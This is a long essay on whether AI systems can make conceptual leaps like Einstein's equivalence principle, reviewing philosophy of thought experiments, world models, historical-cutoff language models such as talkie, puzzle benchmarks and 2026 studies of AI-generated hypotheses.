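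However, Galileo's reasoning does not establish the law Einstein needed. Suppose acceleration depends on a body's material, not its weight, and gold falls with an acceleration one per cent greater than wood does. A kilogram of gold tied to a kilogram of wood would then fall with an acceleration half a per cent greater than that of the wood alone. This involves no contradiction, so only experiments like Newton's and Eötvös's can rule it out. If Galileo did have a direct insight, it went further than his argument supports, and people had to test it like any other guess.

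Nancy Nersessian, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, thinks that people conduct a thought experiment by building a mental model of a situation and running it. For example, someone who wants to know how many windows their home has will often imagine walking through the rooms and count. They had never stored the number as a sentence, but they can get it from the model. On this view, the text of a thought experiment is like instructions for building the model. Nersessian's account is the closest of the three to Zahavy's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it one of the most promising.

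The encyclopedia also names the biggest problem for the mental-model account: explaining how a model that does not consist of statements can change what someone believes. *LLMs can't jump* has the same problem, because an axiom is a statement and an imagined fall is not. *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments* takes another objection from the philosopher Sören Häggqvist, that mental models also have to get their meaning from somewhere. A mental image of a ball approaching a floor could represent a falling ball or a rising floor. Someone has to decide which, so replacing words with images does not by itself solve the grounding problem.

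### The accelerated box as an argument

Einstein's thought experiment can be rewritten in Norton's manner:

1. In a box that accelerates through empty space, released bodies of every material approach the floor with the same acceleration. (From mechanics)
2. In a box at rest in a uniform gravitational field, released bodies of every material fall with the same acceleration. (From experience)
3. If the two accelerations are equal, nobody can tell the boxes apart by dropping things. (From 1 and 2)
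4. No other known experiment tells them apart either. (From experience, as of 1907)
5. If no known experiment tells two situations apart, it is reasonable to assume that all physical processes run alike in both. (A rule of induction)
6. It is therefore reasonable to assume that all physical processes run alike in the two boxes. (From 3, 4 and 5)

The last line is the equivalence principle. Most of the risk is in line 5, which is a poor rule in general. Someone who has only looked at salt and sugar might use it to conclude that they taste the same. Einstein judged that it was a good rule to use here, but the other lines don't guarantee that he was right.

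No step in the argument is about a sensation. In *Relativity*, Einstein describes how the man in the accelerated box feels the floor press against his legs, exactly as he would in a room on Earth, but the man would feel the same pressure even if the equivalence principle were false. If gold fell faster than wood on Earth, a man standing in a closed room still couldn't tell from the pressure on his legs whether the room was accelerating or resting on the ground. He could find out by dropping a gold ring and a wooden button together, because they would land at different times only in the room on the ground. Einstein likewise warns that the man's interpretation depends on gravity giving all bodies the same acceleration. The evidence for the principle is therefore how bodies fall, which can be reported in text.

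Einstein's 1907 article also mentions no man and no sensations. Norton quotes the passage in which Einstein compares two reference systems and finds no reason "in the present state of our experience" to think they differ.

An argument that justifies an idea need not be how someone found it. Norton claims that carrying out a thought experiment consists of carrying out an argument, but critics ask where the premises come from, which his numbered lines do not show. Grba (2024) raises this objection in *The Mystery of Intuition in Einstein's Thought Experiments*. He thinks a tidy reconstruction can falsely suggest that anyone who followed the steps could make a similar discovery. Physicists already knew lines 1 and 2, and Einstein's original step was to put them side by side. The falling man may have led him to do that.

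Grba guesses that Einstein was inspired instead by electromagnetism, where a force can disappear when the observer's motion changes. Einstein's manuscript *Ideas and Methods* supports this guess. Zahavy quotes its passage about the "happiest thought of my life" but leaves out the part right after those words, where Einstein compares gravity with the electric field that a moving magnet produces. When a magnet moves past a coil of wire, an observer beside the coil finds an electric field, while one who travels with the magnet finds none. Einstein says that a gravitational field likewise exists only relative to an observer, then uses the falling man to show it.

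So by Einstein's own account, his idea combined an analogy from theoretical physics with a physical scene. He may have needed both, and we can't tell from a recollection from about 1920 which came first. But the analogy was available in print, since he had opened his 1905 paper on special relativity with the magnet and the coil. Farmer thinks a system without a body could make this sort of connection between two fields from suitable diagrams or equations.

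If Norton is right, text might therefore be enough to state the equivalence principle and to judge whether it is worth pursuing, but it could still be a poor source of the idea. Physical experience is not enough to produce the idea either, because every physicist of the time knew what falling feels like.

### Watching a world and acting in it

Zahavy proposes giving AI systems a world model as a substitute for physical experience. He doesn't think a video generator such as Veo would be enough. In his view, it can show an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in the videos it learned from. He wants a system to be able to intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a simulated lift to see what happens to the person inside.

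Intervening can reveal more about causes than watching alone. Someone who watches a barometer learns that a storm often follows when the needle drops. If they push the needle down with a finger and no storm comes, they also learn that the barometer is not the cause.

Genie, the system Zahavy has in mind, allows limited interventions. DeepMind trained the first version, in 2024, on videos of platform games, with no record of which buttons the players pressed. The system compared successive frames and sorted the changes between them into eight types, which a user could select like buttons on a controller. Given a picture and the selected type of change, it generated the next frame. Genie 3, from August 2025, let users move through generated scenes in real time for a few minutes.

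However, such a model has also learned its answers from recorded scenes. A user can ask it what would happen after an unusual action, but it still produces the continuation that its training makes most likely. Pushing the needle of a real barometer tests a belief about the world, but doing so in simulation tests only what the simulator has learned about barometers. Zahavy recognizes part of this problem and hopes that later versions will work with a consistent description of physical states and not only with images. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee such a description.

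### What a simulator would return

Suppose an AI agent cuts the cable of a simulated lift while the passenger is letting go of a ball. In a real falling lift, the ball would hover beside the passenger's hand. A simulator trained mainly on videos of kitchens, streets and sports fields might show the ball dropping to the floor, because released balls do that in nearly all of those videos. The agent would then miss the observation that struck Einstein in 1907. Adding footage from a space station might correct the mistake, but then the agent would be getting the observation from the footage.

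Developers can avoid this by programming the laws of motion directly. Many physics engines, the programs that move objects in computer games, add the same downward acceleration to every object. The ball then hovers correctly. But the programmer has now assumed that inertial and gravitational mass are equal, and the agent can only rediscover this. Rediscovering it may still be useful, because people often fail to notice what follows from their own assumptions.

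Light is a harder test, because Einstein extended the principle from falling bodies to everything else. A flash of light crosses a box three metres wide in ten billionths of a second. If the box accelerates at the rate of a falling stone, its floor moves closer to the light by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, less than a third of the width of a proton. No camera could record such a small shift, so a simulator could not learn it from video.

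A simulator programmed with the physics of 1907 could calculate the tiny bend of a light ray in the accelerated box from the box's motion alone. For a box at rest on the Earth, it would combine Newton's gravity with the wave theory of light, in which gravity has no influence on light, and the ray would stay straight. An agent that compared the two boxes carefully would conclude that they differ and that the equivalence principle is false. Einstein had to reject that calculation, and he could do so because he treated the equal behaviour of falling bodies as a sign of something more general, which no simulation of the existing theory could have confirmed.

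Zahavy compares deduction to running a program. A simulator is a program, so by his own definitions a world model seems to add more deduction. It can supply the imagined observation in his first stage, but abduction happens in the second, when someone has to find the explanation.

The abstract of *Position* calls translating simulation into formal axioms the critical bottleneck, but the paper does not describe how a system would do this. A recording of the accelerated box contains details that don't belong in the axiom, namely the colour of the walls, the sound of the impact and the shape of each object. The axiom also covers magnets and clocks, which may not be in the recording. A system would have to choose what to leave out, decide how far to generalise, and state the result precisely enough to deduce consequences from it.

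Near the end of his argument, Zahavy suggests that systems may also need strong beliefs about how the world should be, citing Kepler's conviction that the Sun belongs at the centre. Such a belief could guide the choice of what to generalise. But Kepler took this one partly from Neoplatonist philosophy, which he knew from books, so the example does not support the idea that this guidance must come from physical sensation.

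In his reply to Hadamard, Einstein said that the laborious search for words and other conventional signs comes in a second stage, after the play with images. A language model may be better suited to that stage than a world model, because it is trained to put things into words and equations.

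## July to November 2026: attempts to define and test the jump

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an experiment relevant to Zahavy's claim. Developers would train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could arrive at general relativity. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI." Hassabis uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

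The cutoff year for the training texts determines whether a model has to make the jump itself. Einstein published the equivalence principle in his 1907 review article and returned to it in a 1911 paper on how gravity bends light. A model trained on everything published up to 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy treats as the jump. It would still have to discover that the metric is the gravitational field, which Einstein realized in 1912, and then find the field equations. A test of the jump itself would need training texts that end before autumn 1907.

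Einstein wrote both papers in German, and Ricci and Levi-Civita published their review of tensors in French. The task would therefore be much harder for a model trained only on English texts up to 1911 than for one also trained on the German and French journals.

### Models that have read only old books

Several researchers have built historical-cutoff models, which are language models trained only on texts from before a chosen year. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the base model for one version was trained on 22 billion tokens of old text. Hla then trained it further on physics texts and rewarded it for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain.

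One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons, but their maximum energy depends only on the light's colour. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in separate quanta. The model's best answer came close, suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses. But *Science and Technology Daily* reports that the model did not develop this idea and failed in most cases. It usually imitated the phrasing of its old sources without identifying how the phenomena were connected.

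Even the good answer is weaker evidence than it looks. Newton had thought of light as a stream of particles, so nineteenth-century books discuss the idea extensively. Einstein's proposal also specified the energy of each quantum, hν, which explains why colour matters. And someone who knows modern physics can pick out a promising phrase from many poor answers, which a physicist in 1900 could not have done.

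Hla also gave the model the lift thought experiment, which Zahavy thinks Einstein needed to imagine, but it still didn't arrive at general relativity. Zahavy would expect this, since the model had only a description of the lift and no experience of weight. But the model might have failed simply because it was small. A sister model with a cutoff of 1905 has 3.29 billion adjustable values and learned from about 40 billion tokens, according to Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion values in 2020, and few people would have expected it to make discoveries in physics.

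The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, according to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that year because American copyright on works from 1930 has expired. Physicists had known general relativity for fifteen years by then, so talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later discoveries and inventions, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and the 1942 patent for xerography, the process behind the photocopier, but their announcement doesn't report any attempts.

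They did test whether models of this kind could learn to program, although digital computers did not yet exist in 1930. They showed the models a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. Every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, a model had seen a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests some understanding of inverse functions. The change was a sensible step in an unfamiliar subject, but the rest of the function was already in the example.

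### Leaks, bad scans and small models

A historical-cutoff model is useful for this purpose only if its training text contains nothing from after the cutoff, which is hard to achieve. Archives sometimes list a modern book under an old date, and a modern edition of an old book may include a new introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues wrote a filter to remove such texts, but it missed some. When they asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed laws from his New Deal. It could also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

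A leak of this kind would ruin a test of whether a model can arrive at general relativity, because a single encyclopedia article describing gravity as the curvature of spacetime could be enough to produce an impressive answer. Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues started with old etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides, but then used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it. After this training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the numbered lists typical of modern websites.

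Talkie also has trouble with dates before its cutoff. Asked for the current president, it may name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* quotes another answer, in which the president is Mr. Buchanan and Mr. Lincoln will probably succeed him, which would make the year 1860. According to Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, Duvenaud thinks the model isn't yet clever enough to work out its own cutoff. A model that mixes up seventy years of opinion would have trouble identifying which problems in physics were still open. Einstein's starting point in 1907, for example, was a conflict between Newton's 1687 theory of gravity and his own 1905 theory of special relativity.

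Text quality is a further problem, because someone had to scan every page from 1930 and the scanning software often garbled the words. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary scans performed only 30 per cent as well as one trained on texts typed by people. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts. To see how much the old texts limited talkie's performance, Levine and colleagues trained a model of the same design on modern web pages. Talkie did about as well on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge, and removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 only halved the gap.

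Larger models are possible, but the supply of old text limits their size. In April, Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. A cutoff of 1907 would leave less text. Zahavy's argument concerns the much stronger models of 2026, which he thinks could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. The original ChatGPT could not reliably have done that, so if a historical model of similar ability failed Hassabis's test, we would not know whether it could not make the jump or wasn't good enough at physics.

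Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same model problems that need no new axiom. A model with a cutoff of 1900 could try to derive a result that physicists deduced from Maxwell's equations a few years later. If it succeeded but repeatedly failed to find new axioms, that would be good evidence for Zahavy's claim. If it failed at both, as a model of talkie's size probably would, the experiment would provide little evidence about the jump. Success would be more informative than failure if the researchers could rule out leaks.

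### A puzzle with its obvious answer ruled out

Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato took a different approach in August, replacing historical physics with invented puzzles. In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* they divide a jump into four steps, each with its own question:

1. How does a model complete partial data by default?
2. If new constraints rule out that answer, can the model find the correct one?
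3. Does the new structure agree with later observations?
4. How do earlier jumps affect later ones?

They measure the first two. They define a default using category theory, the mathematics of structures and the maps between them. Category theory has two standard ways, called Kan extensions, to complete a partial structure from the data alone. The researchers check whether a model gives one of these answers when nothing rules it out.

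Their smallest puzzle can be retold as a question about how many dancers are on a stage. The data show that there is at least one, Anna. At each signal the dancers may change places, but Anna never moves, and after two signals everyone is back where they started. The default answer is that Anna is alone and the signal does nothing. But suppose the signal must move somebody and there are at most three dancers. Since Anna can't move, another dancer must, and that dancer needs a partner to swap places with. There must then be exactly three dancers, two of whom don't appear in the data.

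Answers to this puzzle may contain up to four dancers, which allows 25 ways to fill in the tables. Three of these are correct, differing only in how they number the dancers, so a random choice succeeds 12 per cent of the time. Longer puzzles chain several such stages, which lowers the chance of a lucky guess to less than one in a billion. All the puzzles use made-up words, so a model can't answer them by recalling textbooks.

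Shi and colleagues tested fourteen models. These are some of the results for the basic chains:

| Model | Default answer when nothing ruled it out | Correct when the constraints required the default | Correct when they excluded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 83% | 71% |
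| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 100% | 1% |

Across all the experiments, the models gave the excluded default once in 13,300 answers. They failed in other ways. Llama, which answers without first writing out its reasoning, nearly always broke one of the rules, while gpt-oss, a much smaller model that reasons first, was almost always right. Several of the reasoning models ran out of space. When four of them were allowed to write 50% more, their correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

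Shi and colleagues say that several models can jump at the second step. This is fair on their definition, but Zahavy could easily reply that the puzzle is a deduction by his definitions. The answer follows from the constraints, as the three-sentence argument about Anna proves, and he already accepts that language models can deduce. A conventional program also solves the smaller puzzles in about two seconds at most by trying every possibility, without anything like Einstein's intuition.

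The result still rules out one explanation of why models might fail to jump, namely that they cannot abandon their first answer. But an answer suggested by a few lines of invented data is probably easier to abandon than one that appears in thousands of textbooks. In Zhang's experiment with altered laws of physics, strong models went back to using ordinary physics despite being given evidence against it. Shi and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Patrick Cooper and Alvaro Velasquez in which models must form a hypothesis that overrides one expectation while leaving unrelated ones intact. On this benchmark, the leading models did far worse than a program that follows explicit rules.

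The third step would come closer to Einstein's situation. If the puzzle allowed four dancers instead of three, two answers would satisfy every constraint: Anna and a swapping pair, or those three plus a dancer who stands still. Only a later observation, such as a glimpse of two motionless dancers, could decide between them. In 1913 Einstein's theory and Nordström's were in a similar position until someone could measure whether gravity bends light.

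In the fourth step, a later constraint can conflict with an answer that was reasonable at the time. If a new rule allows only one dancer to stand still, anyone who chose four dancers has to change that choice. Einstein had to give up flat space in the same way. Shi and colleagues prove that such dead ends exist but haven't tested whether models can escape them, because their current set-up treats the earlier answer as fixed data. They cite a conjecture by Diego Saldaña-Ulloa that giving up an axiom is the part of discovery that cannot be reduced to anything else.

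Einstein faced a harder problem still, because nobody gave him the constraints or told him what form the answer should take. Shi and colleagues don't test whether a system can work these out for itself, or what makes someone start looking. It isn't obvious how they could, because their grading relies on each puzzle having exactly one correct structure, and a researcher who asks for a new set of axioms has no answer key. Mullainathan suggests to *Science and Technology Daily* that AI systems in science should be judged on simplicity and explanatory scope as well as predictive accuracy. Einstein used similar standards, but he and Nordström could both appeal to simplicity.

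### When is an error too costly to keep?

Balani and Panda's August paper is about what makes someone abandon an axiom. In place of Einstein it uses Planck, who later called his own step "an act of desperation". Every theory has errors, and physicists put up with most of them. A measurement that is two per cent off may point to a faulty instrument or a rough approximation. A prediction of infinite energy in a warm oven is different, because no correction to the apparatus will make it finite. Balani and Panda argue that physicists must give up a theory's rules when keeping them causes more problems than changing them.

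They mean cost literally. If ε is the size of a system's error and E_cost the physical cost of the computation, they require

∂E_cost/∂ε > 0.

In words, a larger error has to use more energy. They think the nervous system meets this condition, since an unresolved surprise increases attention and arousal. A language model with fixed settings doesn't, because a false sentence takes no more electricity than a true one of the same length. They conclude that nothing would force such a model to drop a bad axiom, and they suggest hardware in which every error triggers corrections, and larger errors use more energy to correct.

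For evidence they turn to an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin on Llama models of different sizes. The largest answered every question about established results correctly, but only 17 per cent of those that required reasoning well beyond its likely training data. Yet its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, hardly changed, so it was about as confident on the questions it usually got wrong as on those it always got right. This is a weakness, because a system that can't detect when its answers are unreliable won't detect when its assumptions need questioning, but the experiment doesn't show that energy is what's missing.

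Einstein's case fits the criterion badly. Between 1913 and 1915 he believed the Entwurf theory, which was wrong, and there is no reason to think that believing it took more energy than believing a correct theory. The extra work began when he noticed that it failed for rotation. An error can put pressure on a person or machine only if they have detected it. An AI agent whose program fails a test will often keep working until the test passes, so detecting an error already leads it to do extra computation. This provides much of the pressure Balani and Panda are looking for, although it doesn't satisfy their formula, which concerns the energy used by each operation.

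Nothing infinite forced Einstein to give up Newton's theory either. Poincaré and Minkowski saw the same conflict with special relativity and found an easy repair. On Balani and Panda's account, Poincaré and Minkowski behaved reasonably, and Einstein's dissatisfaction needs explaining. Unlike most of the 2026 experiments, Balani and Panda's criterion is explicitly about new axioms, but it suits a crisis such as Planck's better than the discovery Zahavy chose.

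Balani and Panda make two predictions that would count against their proposal if wrong, but they have tested neither. In a system built to their specification, the internal cost should rise as the system's accuracy falls, and its hypotheses should get worse more slowly than those of current models as problems become more complicated. If only the first prediction held, the system would be better at detecting its own errors but no better at finding new ideas.

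### Collins on language and communities

The sociologist Harry Collins would look outside the individual mind for the missing ingredient. He begins with BACON, a program that supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion in the 1980s. BACON found a pattern in numbers that people had already cleaned up to fit the laws. Kepler had to work out what to look for and which differences between observations mattered, and Collins regards that as a large part of establishing the laws.

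He calls a field "hypernormal" if its scientists agree on what exists and how it behaves but can't explore all the possibilities themselves. His example is molecular biology, where he accepts that AI can make discoveries, such as predicting how proteins fold. At the frontier, scientists are still arguing about what counts as a result, and they need new words for problems that nobody foresaw. He argues that only a community can create such a language. No single person decides how English develops, and people learn a specialist language by spending time with those who use it. Language models imitate members of these communities very well by learning from what the communities have written, but that doesn't make them participants in the argument while the language is still changing.

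Fabry and Buisson attributed their solar measurements to pressure, and Einstein to gravity. The dispute supports Collins's point about data. Physicists needed decades of work on the Sun and on instruments to agree about what such measurements showed, so no model could have learned the answer from texts written in 1911.

General relativity fits the point about language less well. Einstein needed unfamiliar mathematics, but Ricci and Levi-Civita had published it more than a decade earlier. Grossmann found it for him, and a well-read machine could give that kind of help. When Einstein thought of the falling man, he was working in a patent office, not among specialists in gravity. He still read journals and talked physics with friends, but the new use of the old language came before most of the community adopted it.

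Collins's limit is also wider than Zahavy's, because it affects any hypothesis in a field where the data are in dispute, even one that changes no axiom. But it doesn't depend on whether an AI system has a body, and it might not be permanent. If membership in a scientific community depends on taking part in its conversations, AI systems that work with scientists every day may come closer to it than systems that have only read their papers.

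### New hypotheses in working science

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank research hypotheses, is a good test of how much AI can do where the basic assumptions are settled. The laboratory confirmations that *The Socratic PAUSE* mentions concern selected predictions, so they don't give a success rate. They also don't change the basic assumptions of biology. If a drug that Co-Scientist proposed were found to suppress leukaemia cells, biologists would learn about the drug and the cells but wouldn't have to change their idea of what a cell is.

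A more controlled experiment, *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), gives a better idea of the success rate. The researchers trained language models on two tasks: writing chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and proposing changes to a DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of gene regulation. An answer counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is a small version of Hassabis's test, using modern data and known answers, and the models passed it some of the time.

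The models passed more often when their training data contained more facts that appeared exactly once. This follows an old idea in statistics. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more in the area still to see. Likewise, a model trained on data with many one-off facts puts more probability on statements it has never seen, and any discovery has to be among those.

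So do many falsehoods. If γ is the share of a model's plausible new statements that are true, weighted by how often it makes them, the expected ratio of discoveries to errors is

γ/(1 − γ).

The model makes one error for every discovery when half the statements are true, and 99 when one in a hundred is true. Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude that a model that discovers things must also make things up, and that more ambitious science brings more errors per discovery. Axioms pose a further difficulty because the theory assumes a fixed set of possible statements. That set can include the chemical formula of a material nobody has made, but a new axiom may need concepts that would have to be added to the set first.

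Scientists also have to recognise a good idea among the bad ones. The largest study of this is Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. Evans wrote to the scientists behind 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, asking them to assess ideas that language models had developed from those papers. The 6,749 who replied rated how new and feasible each idea was, how likely it was to be true, and whether they would want to adopt it.

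Models that answered without reasoning first tended to produce the same few ideas, while reasoning models produced a wider range. But no model proposed a null hypothesis without prompting. A null hypothesis says that something makes no difference, for example that a treatment has no effect. Human scientists suggest them more freely. This gap matters for physics too, because the equivalence principle is a kind of null claim. It denies any local difference between uniform acceleration and uniform gravity. Einstein's rejection of absolute simultaneity also began with dropping an assumption.

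The study concerns hypotheses within existing fields, not including physics, so it can't show that a model would miss an idea like Einstein's. But it does suggest that people might miss one if a model produced it, because the scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own and valued probable ideas above new ones. Automated judges' ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'. But a model that Evans trained on the scientists' ratings matched their judgements about as consistently as human peer reviewers match one another. Such a model also learns the scientists' preference for probable ideas. Most physicists who knew of Einstein's objection to the repaired versions of Newton's theory thought the effect too small to matter, so a model trained on their opinions would probably have rated the objection as unimportant.
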